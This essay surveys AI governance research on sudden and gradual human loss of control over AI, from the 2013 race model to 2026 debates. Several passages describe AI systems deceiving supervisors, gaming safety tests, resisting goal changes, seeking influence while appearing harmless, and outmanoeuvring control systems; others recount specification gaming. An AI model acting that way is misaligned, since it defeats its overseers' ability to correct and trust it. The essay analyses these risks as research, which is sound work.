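Armstrong and colleagues, who modelled AI races, had recommended mergers to make them safer, but Forethought considered the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single leading project. A merger could therefore lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk of a coup, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

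Forethought advised governments not to centralise AI development unless they had to in order to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they did centralise it. It also wanted developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Sharing would make it harder for one person to seize power, but it could reduce the leading developer's advantage, which makes a race more dangerous in some models.

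Dafoe had asked for the arrangement that would infringe least on people's freedom while still preventing disaster. An agency that could inspect and stop AI projects, but not run one, might come closer to this than a single world project. Anyone who seized the agency could still spy on rivals and shut them down, but would not automatically gain an obedient workforce or army.

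## Where loss of control to AI appears in these documents

In most of the early research on races, nuclear war and concentrated power, the harm comes from people who use AI or compete over it. Even an AI system that helps someone seize power still takes orders from a person. Researchers did consider a sudden loss of human control over AI, which is the disaster behind the 2013 race model and one of the four catastrophes in the 2018 agenda. They mostly overlooked a gradual loss, in which people hand over decisions step by step. The closest thing to it in the agenda is a single sentence about competition, which no section follows up.

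### What each document covers

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) asked what good policy would look like if machines far more intelligent than people arrived this century. They had a first version in 2016 and version 4.3 by 2018, so they were working on it around the time the agenda was written.

| Document | Sudden loss | Gradual loss | Role in the argument |
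|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Yes, as the disaster | No | An outcome of skimping on safety, reduced to a probability |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Yes, as misaligned superhuman AI | Partly, as value erosion | Outcomes that competition makes likelier; technical researchers handle the design of safe systems |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2016–2020 | Yes, as destruction caused by AI | Partly, as "evolutionary dynamics" | Outcomes that policy should prevent |
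| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, February 2019 | Not by name | No | A kind of accident, which others had already studied |
| Askell and colleagues, July 2019 | Not in their list of structural risks | No | At most an unnamed outcome of careless development |

In one part of the agenda, loss of control is a cause rather than an outcome. Under great-power war, Dafoe included crises that AI escalates faster than people can manage. Leaders could lose control of such a crisis even if no AI system had goals of its own.

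Bostrom and colleagues were the most specific about how a race could lead to a sudden loss of control. Developers in a hurry may spend less on safety research and refuse to wait for control methods to be installed and tested. They may also reject methods that use a lot of computing power or make the system perform worse. The paper has much less on gradual change. Bostrom and colleagues warned that evolutionary dynamics might push AI development in bad directions that nobody could avoid without effective global coordination. In their example, countries that protect digital workers from exploitation could lose business to countries that do not, which concerns the welfare of artificial minds rather than people's loss of influence.

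### The third and fourth catastrophes

Dafoe thought of the agenda's third catastrophe, superhuman AI that is "not fully aligned with human values", as an acute danger, which is much closer to a sudden loss of control than a gradual one. He introduced the fourth catastrophe as something that could happen even if people escaped "the previous three acute risks". Without that remark, the third catastrophe could describe either kind of loss. One system might seize power overnight, or thousands of slightly misaligned systems might take over business and government over thirty years.

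He claimed that racing makes this catastrophe much more likely and cited the 2013 model, which assumes the link. Still, his claim connected a structural cause to a sudden loss of control before anyone used the term "structural risk".

The fourth catastrophe, value erosion, is harder to classify. Actors gradually give up what they value to stay competitive, and no system has to malfunction. The retailer that hands over its decisions to keep up with its rivals is a similar case.

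But losing values is different from losing control. A company that gives up its customers' privacy to keep pace with a rival has sacrificed something it may have cared about, yet its executives still make every decision. A hospital might let software choose treatments because the software is better at it. The hospital gives up nothing it values at any step, but after twenty years its doctors may no longer be able to tell when to overrule the software. The definition of value erosion covers the company but not the hospital. It also doesn't mention AI, although it appears in a list of risks from advanced AI.

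The rest of the agenda discusses totalitarianism under domestic politics, war under international security, and misalignment under AI safety, but it has no section on value erosion, the fourth catastrophe. The closest passage is the one on races. Dafoe feared that racers would trade away values including accountability and democracy, which depend to some extent on human control over decisions, but he did not list that control itself.

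### The chapter on AI safety

The agenda's chapter on AI safety runs from page 25 to page 33, and its chapter on international security, which includes the material on races, runs from page 41 to page 47. Page counts are a crude measure, and references to technical papers fill a good part of the safety chapter. That chapter's contents are better evidence that safety was more than an afterthought.

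Dafoe began with systems that cause accidents because they are "too dumb". Microsoft failed to foresee that its chatbot Tay would learn from Twitter users to make offensive statements. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms made 20,000 erroneous trades and US stock markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars. Automatic safety mechanisms had to stop the crash because people could not step in fast enough.

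More advanced systems can cause accidents by being "too clever" and finding solutions that their designers did not intend. One AI in a boat-racing game earned its reward by driving in circles. In another experiment, researchers used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillating circuit, and got a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers.

Dafoe then wrote that future AI systems may understand the people who supervise them and become better at persuading and deceiving them. As the systems pass human abilities in some areas, they may be able to "intelligently out-maneuver human built control systems". This is the agenda's clearest description of how humans could suddenly lose control of AI.

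Dafoe went on to summarise earlier thinking about superintelligence, which held that high intelligence is compatible with any goal. Whatever its goal, a system will have reasons to acquire power and resources and to resist changes to the goal. Safety tests may not reveal this, because the system may be too complex for its supervisors to understand, or may recognise the tests and game them. What people want is also hard to state precisely enough for a machine to pursue safely. Dafoe thought some of the most dangerous failures were those nobody had foreseen yet.

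He compared the problem to controlling companies. Enron used creative accounting to report false profits, and Volkswagen deceived regulators about its emissions, even though both firms employed people with common sense and the regulators were roughly as intelligent as the managers. A powerful AI system might lack common sense and be much more intelligent than the institutions that supervise it.

To show that the danger deserved attention, Dafoe cited the survey of AI researchers he had used for his forecasts. Most respondents expected superhuman AI to be beneficial, but most also gave at least a 15% chance that it would be bad on balance or worse, and at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

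The last part of the chapter connects this to governance. If safe AI is moderately hard to build, a lot depends on incentives. Companies may already have good reasons to be careful, as bridge builders do. If not, they may acquire them after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation, provided people can recover from those accidents. The world might also muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons, or every effort might fail because of profit, power and overconfidence.

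Dafoe thought the pessimistic view was most plausible if reckless developers had no accidents to warn them and if safety depended on having enough time at the end of development. He imagined someone saying that the problem would be manageable with two years to work on the finished system, and almost impossible without them. In that case, a rival one year behind could determine whether people keep control. He suggested that measures such as protection for whistleblowers, a voice for AI scientists in decisions, and technical checks on what a system can do might help.

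Later in the agenda, he wrote that good institutions should be capable of "ensuring safety from non-aligned AI". He therefore considered misaligned AI a problem for both governance and engineering.

### A footnote and a passage on systemic risks

The argument that Dafoe's agenda neglected loss of control starts with its abstract, which lists job losses, inequality, oligopoly, totalitarianism, shifts in national power, strategic instability and a race that sacrifices safety. Only the race comes close to misalignment, and someone who read only the abstract would not learn that misaligned AI might cause extinction. An abstract is a poor guide to a 53-page document, but far more people read abstracts than full documents.

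In a footnote to the title of the safety chapter, Dafoe wrote that AI safety and AI governance can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work needed to build beneficial AI. Under this scheme, every task belongs to exactly one field. For example, designing a system that accepts correction is a safety task, while getting companies to adopt the design is a governance task.

If people lose control gradually while every system does what its maker intended, engineers have nothing to repair. Under the footnote's split, the problem therefore belongs to governance, but the agenda's governance chapters call for no work on it. Dafoe also did not keep strictly to the split. Three pages later, he included reducing misuse and "emergent" risks in AI safety, although both also depend heavily on institutions.

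The passage on "AI systemic risks" comes close to filling the gap. Dafoe observed that early thinking about superintelligence concerned accidents, meaning bad outcomes from one system, and contrasted these with outcomes that emerge from many agents at once. Companies handing decisions to AI because their rivals do would be a good example of the second kind.

His only example, however, was nuclear war, for which he cited the RAND report and a draft of the paper by Horowitz and colleagues before returning to the definition of AI safety in the next paragraph. Nuclear war was a natural example because it is easy to picture and researchers had already begun to study it. It also showed how a perspective broad enough to include gradual loss of control could lead to a research programme on deterrence.

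Zwetsloot and Dafoe went further in the essay that introduced the term "structural risk". They wrote that analysts had "done a good job" of describing misuse and accidental failures, and turned to other dangers. In their scheme, a system that escapes its makers counts as an accident because the makers did not intend that behavior. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not deny that this could happen, but they considered it a subject that others had covered.

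### Why gradual loss received so little attention

The best-documented explanation is a division of labour with technical researchers. Dafoe made this division in his footnote and ended the safety chapter with a list of organisations already doing the technical work, including DeepMind, OpenAI and FHI itself. In a 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he described work on alignment and control as "almost exclusively being done by AI researchers" and thought it would benefit from experts in social science and governance.

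This explains fairly well why governance researchers wrote little about sudden loss of control. It does not explain the neglect of gradual loss. By Dafoe's own account, most early safety research was about single systems, so nobody specialised in a problem that fixing a single system could not solve.

Another explanation is that the researchers adapted their writing to policymakers, who might have dismissed talk of runaway machines. This mostly doesn't fit the agenda, because Dafoe's intended readers already prioritised extreme risks and he put extinction on the seventh page. He may have kept it out of the abstract to avoid alarming a wider audience, but that is only an inference. The explanation is more plausible for the 2019 essay in *Lawfare*, whose readers knew about deterrence and might have known little about misalignment. In 2022 Dafoe remarked that out-of-control AI "can seem implausible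 to some" and suggested an easier way into the subject. He was therefore thinking about sceptical readers by then, but this doesn't show that he had removed anything for their sake in 2019.

A third explanation, also an inference, is that the tools of social science suited some of these risks better than others. Dafoe's academic work had been on great-power conflict and, according to 80,000 Hours, technological determinism. In the agenda, he advised researchers to favour questions that suited their expertise and that they could tackle in isolation or reduce to matters of fact. Races and nuclear deterrence met that standard fairly well. Value erosion met it less well, because it has no endpoint and people disagree about what would count as a loss.

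This explanation fits the evidence best because it can account for why a catastrophe was listed but got no section of its own, but it is incomplete. The same advice included looking for neglected questions, and value erosion was certainly one. Economists also had well-developed theories of how competition can leave everyone worse off. The available tools may therefore have delayed work on gradual loss, but they did not rule it out.

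### Dafoe's later statements

By 2020 Dafoe was paying more attention to gradual change. Writing for effective altruists, he distinguished three perspectives on advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few machines become vastly more capable than everyone else. In the ecology perspective, many systems develop side by side, some like agents and others more like services or companies. In the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which could transform society even if each system were fairly mundane.

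Dafoe thought that people worried about existential risk usually preferred the superintelligence perspective because it described the most concrete ways for humans to lose all power. His example of an AI ecology was the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace people economically without any single moment of takeover. Dafoe now presented this gradual loss of control as a possible route to catastrophe.

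Dafoe also expanded on the idea of value erosion. A reader objected that competition often makes products safer, since parents and drivers will pay extra for safety. Dafoe replied that he meant only the part of safety that does not help a competitor win. This makes the claim easier to defend but narrower, because it no longer implies that competition will make products less safe overall.

In the 2022 handbook chapter, Dafoe sorted risks into four groups, with one for control and alignment and another for value erosion. He made the control problem easier to understand by comparing it with political order. Societies have always struggled to control armies, companies and parties. President Kennedy, for instance, had trouble with his own military chiefs during the Cuban Missile Crisis. With a much more intelligent AI system, the people in charge might not know which questions to ask. Dafoe expected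 the problems of controlling AI and controlling organisations to merge as AI strengthened particular organisations. If he is right, it may be hard to tell whether a company's managers have lost control of their AI or the public has lost control of the company.

Dafoe also answered the objection to value erosion that technology and competition have mostly been good for people so far. He replied that earlier revolutions, such as the adoption of farming, did not obviously improve people's lives. The gains since the industrial revolution may have come because machines made human labour more valuable and states needed educated, supportive citizens. AI could end both conditions. Competition might then favour whatever is best adapted to it, including companies, countries or autonomous AI systems that entrench bad values. The 2018 definition had not included AI systems among the possible competitors.

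The chapter still has far more on acute risks. Dafoe estimated how much danger two rival powers might accept by using a game called the war of attrition, in which both sides raise the risk until one backs down. If each side values the prize at a random number between 0 and 100, with an average of 50, then in equilibrium each expects to give up about 17 in competing for it, or a third of the average. Dafoe concluded that a leader who wanted to win as much as to avoid nuclear war might accept up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. He warned that real leaders could do worse because of pride, overconfidence or a poor understanding of the game.

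He offered no similar calculation for value erosion. He acknowledged that his chapter, like the wider literature, "largely focuses on risks of catastrophic accidents", and that gradual risks needed much more work. He thought that because value erosion is slow, it might be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but it might also fail to attract enough attention until bad values were entrenched. The first possibility assumes that people keep the power to respond as values erode, but in a gradual loss of control they would be losing that power.

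### The dispute over the word "accident"

Whether the 2019 documents left out sudden loss of control depends partly on how it is classified. If a company racing its competitors releases an untested system that escapes, the escape looks like an accident even though competition caused it. A list of structural risks that omits such accidents will seem to leave out loss of control, even if competition is the main reason it might happen.

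Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. In Krueger's view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. "Misuse" is the wrong word because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, while "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the disaster coming, which excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger mainly objected to treating the two words as the only options.

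A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggested borrowing finer distinctions from the law. Applied to the company whose system escapes, they would work roughly like this:

- **Intent:** the company wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** it did not want the harm, but knew that harm would follow.
- **Recklessness:** it knew there was a chance of harm and went ahead.
- **Negligence:** it did not know, but should have.
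- **Accident:** nobody could have expected it to know.

A company that had read the research on misalignment would find it hard to claim the last of these.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Krueger that "accident" does assign blame when the subject is a product. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" let people off, because it suggests that the fault lies in the system rather than with anyone in particular. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against "structural", but still thought it was often the more accurate description. People who hear "accident" may conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

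Both were right about part of the problem. Blame is useful when one company could have prevented the disaster, as Boeing could, but less useful when a careful company would have lost its place to a careless one. The two words also imply different remedies, better engineering for one and changed incentives for the other. A race to build powerful AI would probably require both remedies.

Steven Byrnes, who defended the word "accident" in the same discussion, described a case that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Two countries at war each tell a powerful AI system to help them win. Both systems do as the generals ask, and between them they kill everyone, which no general wanted. Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse were not a good pair of categories for existential risk.

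The *Clarifications* post treats the categories as overlapping, and it also distinguishes two kinds of risk. Some risks come from AI itself but have structural causes, and *Clarifications* includes the gradual handover of control to AI among these. Others are older dangers that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. The early governance researchers included both kinds in their definition, but their leading example was nuclear war.

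That example was still in use in February 2022, when the introductory talk *How could AI governance go wrong* illustrated accidents with paper clips, misuse with "some very bad men", and structural risk with nuclear war. The paper clips refer to a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense. Listeners could easily have concluded that loss of control was a kind of accident and not a structural risk.

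### Where the labels stood in 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. It replaces the old division into misuse and accidents with four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment means that a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, while a mistake is harm that the system did not foresee. The paper therefore separates an AI that deceives its supervisors from one that unknowingly overloads a power line, though both were previously called accidents.

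Shah and colleagues extended the older test for structural risks from people to AI systems. Under their definition, changing one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm either. They stressed that their risk areas overlap and do not cover everything. They placed "unintended, active loss of control" under misalignment, one of the two areas the plan addresses.

In 2018 Dafoe left the technical side of alignment to engineers. Seven years later, he and a team made up largely of engineers left structural risks out of their plan and assigned them to governance, because each may need its own solution and many require new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. They did expect some of their technical work to help, for example by giving regulators a way to hold models to loosely worded rules. Both decisions were reasonable, but the engineers' plan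 did not cover a gradual loss of control with no system at fault, and the governance agenda had given it almost no space.

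## Whether these models can describe a gradual loss of control

Researchers who wrote little about gradual loss of control may still have built models that can describe it. We can test this by applying each early model to the same scenario, in which firms and states hand decisions to AI because their rivals do. Every system works as its makers intended, and nobody uses one to attack or cheat anyone, but people still end up with little influence.

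As a made-up example, suppose people pass a tenth of their remaining decisions to AI each year. They keep 90% after one year, 35% after ten and about 12% after twenty. No year stands out as the one in which they lost control, and the yearly change shrinks from ten percentage points in the first year to just over one in the twentieth.

The share of decisions is only a rough guide to influence. A board that delegates 88% of its decisions still runs the company if it keeps the most important ones and can take back the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes permanent disempowerment from routine delegation, in which people keep ways to change the goals and the rules. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A model of the scenario therefore has to track, over time, at least how much influence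 people have and how hard it would be to recover what they have lost.

### The race model and the cooperation game

In the 2013 race model, a winner that chooses full safety, a level of 1, runs no risk of disaster. The scenario fits that case because every system in it works. The model ends when the winner collects its prize, before the scenario's twenty years begin.

The model describes a gradual loss of control better if "safety" means the share of decisions that a firm leaves to people, and if human decisions are assumed to slow the firm down. With full enmity, μ = 1, and no information about capabilities, two teams settled at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2. Under the new definition, people would keep half of the decisions when two firms compete and a fifth when five do. This is a reasonable account of why competition encourages delegation.

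The new reading does not fit the harm, because the model counts only disasters, whereas in the scenario the harm is that humans no longer make the decisions. The teams also choose only once, so delegating this year cannot make it harder to refuse next year. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's later models can respond to each other over time, but the harm is still a disaster that happens at a particular moment.

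The scenario gets the best score in the cooperation game because both companies do their safety work, which earns each of them 4 a round in the earlier illustration. If they play twenty rounds, one a year, people's share of decisions falls to 12% and each company collects 80, the same total it would have collected if people had kept every decision.

Askell and colleagues' definition of responsible development could partly cover a gradual loss of control, because it requires that most people would find a system's risks tolerable, and those risks could include a loss of influence. But each company assesses only its own systems. If 1,000 companies each shift 0.01% of the remaining decisions to AI every year, together they shift about a tenth of those decisions, and each can truthfully report that its own contribution is negligible.

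We could also change the game so that "cooperating" means keeping people in charge. If managers value this but each company gains by delegating, no matter what its rival does, they face a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome a rule that bound them all. If they care only about profit, they may be happy to delegate. The loss then falls on everyone else, as a negative externality, and the companies would probably lobby against the rule. We cannot distinguish these cases in the original game because it does not include human influence.

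### War, rulers and eroded values

Nuclear strategists judge stability by whether any state has a reason to strike first. Two states could hand early warning, logistics and military planning to AI over twenty years while each kept submarines that would survive an attack. Strategists would call this stable, even if no general on either side could still understand the plans. Their research does describe one pressure to delegate to AI, the fear of being too slow against a rival that acts at machine speed, but it treats war as the harm to avoid.

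Research on concentrated power comes closer to describing the mechanism, because it explains how AI could free rulers from depending on other people. But in its examples, someone still gives the orders. In the scenario, even the executive who replaced the workforce loses influence, because overruling the AI would mean falling behind. The Windfall Clause would not prevent this, because it would share profits but not control.

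Value erosion from competition, the fourth catastrophe in Dafoe's 2018 agenda, best fits a gradual loss of control, because the pressure comes from rivals and no system has to malfunction. It identifies a cause but does not specify what quantity falls or how fast, so it cannot distinguish a society in which people make 90% of decisions from one in which they make 12%. It also does not explain why people could not reverse the change later.

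### Getting what we can measure

Within a year of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, other researchers had begun to describe the process. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure that he thought was more likely than the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Software can learn by trial and error to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but helping the same person work out whether the candidate deserves the vote is much harder, because nobody can score the result quickly.

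Machine learning widens this gap by making it easy to search through huge numbers of strategies. For example, software might help a police force reduce complaints from 1,000 a month to 600. If 100 of the drop came from less crime and the other 300 from victims who had given up complaining, the force would report a 40% improvement when the real one was at most 10%. People can correct the measure for a while, but Christiano expected that the whole system would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and that attempts to correct it would rely on systems that also pursue easily measured goals.

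People might really be getting richer during this period, and well-informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thought there might never be a point at which everyone recognised the failure. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Dafoe's value erosion involves the same competitive pressure, but Christiano also explains how AI turns it into a loss of control.

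The second half of his account describes a more sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems would behave well in order to gain it. They would be useful and appear harmless until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a rapid collapse. A gradual loss of control can therefore lead to a sudden one, so it is risky to assign the two to separate fields.

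Christiano presented both halves as consequences of failing to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their users want. The police software is misaligned by that standard, since its users wanted less crime, but by a looser standard it works as intended because it does what its buyer specified. Much of the later argument about gradual loss of control depends on which standard people use.

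### Processes with no single agent at fault

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) included gradual loss of control in a research agenda written mainly for AI researchers, which listed 29 directions for technical work. Alongside the release of powerful misaligned systems, it described four hazardous social conditions: unsafe development races (the best-studied danger in the governance literature), economic displacement of humans, human enfeeblement, and poor public discussion of existential safety.

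Their agenda also sorted research by how many people delegate to how many AI systems. Most work on alignment concerns one person and one system, but Critch and Krueger included cases with many people, many systems or both. They argued that AI could threaten human survival without reaching human-level intelligence. They did not try to show that any of this was likely.

Andrew Critch developed the idea in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A process is *agent-agnostic* if it doesn't much matter who carries out each step, and *robust* if it continues when someone interferes with one participant. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The leader may change, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

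His main story, the "production web", runs as follows:

1. Companies start using software that recommends better business decisions, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. The software replaces managers and then most other workers. Highly automated companies increasingly trade with one another because they are faster.
3. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed.
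4. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content.
5. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

Critch then changed the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give in. Every version ends the same way because the competitive pressure to produce more is the same. Fixing or shutting down one system would not be enough, so Critch also wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce that pressure.

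He counted the 2013 work on races and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk as successes of this kind of thinking, but noted that Zwetsloot and Dafoe paid little attention to the feedback that keeps a harmful process going. This criticism is fair and also applies to the other early models, which explain why someone takes a dangerous step but seldom why that step makes the next one harder to avoid.

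The production web does not quite meet the terms of the scenario, because the companies' real objectives are misaligned with human survival. An AI chief executive that truly served its shareholders would surely warn the board before letting them run out of water. But the board may have told it to stop asking for approval, because every meeting slows the company down and rival boards have already stopped holding them. Each board might dislike the result and still be unable to stop unless the others did too.

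The strength of this pressure depends on how much a company gives up to look after people. Suppose one company reinvests all its income and another spends 5% of its income on human welfare, and each grows in proportion to what it reinvests. When the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown about 79-fold. If the second spent half its income on welfare, it would have grown only tenfold. At 5%, governments could remove the disadvantage with a modest tax on the first company. The production web is much more plausible if the main disadvantage is the time that human approval takes, because a tax would not make approval faster.

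### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered a more general explanation. People control institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and less visibly, because economies, cultures and states cannot work without them. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken.

In the *economy*, employers have to pay people because they need human labor, and people spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and companies have less reason to produce what people want. People may still choose freely what to buy, but with a smaller share of the money.

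*Culture* has had a similar limit. Beliefs that left their followers unable to work or raise children tended to disappear with them. If AI can produce most stories, arguments and companionship, and the economy no longer needs productive people, ideas that are bad for people can spread without that limit.

A *state* that no longer needs its people has less reason to look after them, as Dafoe had already argued. It also has less reason to fear them. Suppose taxes on people's work and spending bring in 80% of a government's revenue. A general strike that halved these taxes would cost the government 40% of its revenue. If they brought in only 5%, the same strike would cost it 2.5%. Politicians might also rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws, until human judgement looked like a source of delay or a security risk.

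These changes can reinforce one another. Companies with more money can shape opinion and lobby for favourable laws, and a public used to relying on AI may not object. Reforming one institution is harder when the people who would normally demand reform are losing influence in the others. The earlier models lacked this feedback. Because of it, Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become practically irreversible, and they treat it as an existential risk even if people survive.

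Kulveit and colleagues' main addition to Dafoe's argument about the state is the claim that leaders, too, could eventually lose control. An oil-rich monarch who neglects the public, by contrast, still decides how to spend the money.

### Whether well-aligned AI would prevent it

That last step is the most disputed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing versions of the story are cases of either misaligned AI or some people gaining power over others. The notes rate scenarios in which all people lose power despite well-aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as either of those. This is one critic's guess, but the reasons behind it are worth taking seriously.

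One reason is that people can keep their wealth even if they lose their wages, because by default humans own the machines. Even if AI systems could earn money, governments could tax it. If AI systems earned 40% of all income and paid half of that in tax, people would still receive 80% of all income. With that much money, people could continue to decide which films, ideas and companions were worth producing.

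In Christiano's earlier account of how this might go wrong, investors could "own" increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was having an effect. That reply depends on misaligned advisers, so the critic could reasonably count it as support for their own view. A better reply is that wealth is only as secure as the government that protects it, and most people own very little. The critic accepts the second point and expects extreme inequality.

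The critic also doubts that the leaders of a few countries and companies would let themselves lose control, because if alignment works, they will have truthful AI assistants to warn them. But a warning does not change the payoffs, so it would not get them out of a prisoner's dilemma. The critic answers that a small number of leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can keep an agreement, especially if AI helps them negotiate and check compliance. Whether they could depends heavily on the number of competitors and how easily they can verify one another's conduct, and the early governance researchers did study both.

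Whether an AI warns people also depends on whom it works for, and most advanced systems will probably work for organisations. An assistant that faithfully serves a ministry may have no instruction to tell citizens that the ministry no longer needs them. People may not want to hear the warning either. To make the best case for gradual disempowerment, the critic imagines about 20 leading AI companies, hundreds of smaller ones adapting their models, and several rival blocs of countries. In this scenario, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing more over to AI. People who object use AI less and so fall behind. The critic found this version more convincing than expected.

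A gradual loss of control assumes moderately misaligned AI, which would not seize power but would also fail to protect its users' real interests. One critic suspects that this state would not last, because millions of fast AI systems would be working on alignment and would either make steady progress or prove misaligned enough to sabotage the work. This objection is weaker if the obstacle is commercial rather than technical. Companies might know how to build a more truthful assistant but find that a flattering one sells better.

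Like Dafoe, the critic thinks a slow problem may be easier to manage once it is visible, and adds that people will then have better AI to help them. In the opening illustration, though, people who waited ten years would have to respond with 35% of their original share of decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives another reason for doubt, which is that governments tend to attend to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, while people's economic role slowly declines.

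*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for companies run by AI, is more optimistic about politics. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment should be political. The policy-myopia paper describes how people could keep those powers but lose real control, as elections continue but representatives approve recommendations from systems that voters and politicians cannot understand. Both could be right at different times. Voting gives people more control while they can still judge what they are voting on, which is a reason to use political power early.

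Handing over decisions might also be good for people. The critic points out that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to delegate to a better decision-maker could be a grave mistake. Many of Kulveit and colleagues' remedies would slow the replacement of people, which would be a real loss if the AI were trustworthy. But letting people take decisions back gives up less than a ban on delegation does, and it protects them if their trust is misplaced.

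The critic's argument about the leaders is more convincing, since it is hard to see how a handful of well-advised people with the power to regulate every AI company would all lose control without some failure of alignment. But markets and elections could still stop responding to nearly everyone else, even if no one had set out to seize power. The critic accepts that this route to concentrated power would differ from a coup. The research on power could describe the outcome, but would need the feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account to explain how it comes about.

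### Models and tests since 2025

Researchers have since tried to make the process precise. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets it out as a flowchart in which more capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. It classifies the risk as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that harm need not grow in proportion to its cause. The flowchart shows where a government could step in. A generous public income, for example, would prevent the last step. But it would protect people from poverty without restoring their influence, so the flowchart covers only part of what Kulveit and colleagues feared.

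*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes a variable for human agency, which is low when people have little influence at the time of the assessment. A low value would not prove that the loss was permanent, and dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. In a hypothetical case with a 50% chance that society comes to depend deeply on AI, a 40% chance that people then lose meaningful influence, and a 30% chance that they can never recover it, the risk of permanent disempowerment is 6%. Using the chance of dependence alone as the estimate would overstate that risk about eightfold.

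*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in two of the best-known gradual scenarios, including one by Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment could instead cause a revolt or an economic depression that stopped the data centres from growing. A model that left out such resistance would make the decline look smoother and more certain than it is. The opening illustration has this fault because it uses a constant rate of one tenth a year.

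Evidence about individuals is easier to collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in how people actually use language models. It counts people as disempowered if relying on AI leads them to a distorted view of reality, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Following a chatbot's advice does not by itself count as disempowerment, just as following a doctor's would not.

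The study links this to the larger process by suggesting that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Someone who wants to keep up may then have to rely on an assistant. But it treats the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe as more permanent and structural. A society could lose control of its institutions even if every chatbot gave its users excellent advice, so studies of conversations can detect only some of the danger. Researchers would also need to measure how often officials and managers overrule AI, and what they lose when they do.

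### The 2026 dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand over decisions to AI at all. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people ought to use once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also defended human agency.

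Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its story.

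Amodei's distinction makes sense for any single task. In the scenario, though, firms and states delegate pricing, then hiring, then planning, each of them a task, without asking AI to govern. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. He is not a neutral judge of his competitors, but all these companies sell systems that automate increasingly complex work, whatever their leaders think of a handover.

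He said companies might need to slow or stop in some cases, including severe job losses and AI that develops its own successors without enough human supervision. A company that slowed down alone would be in much the same position as a retailer that stopped letting AI set its prices while its rivals continued.
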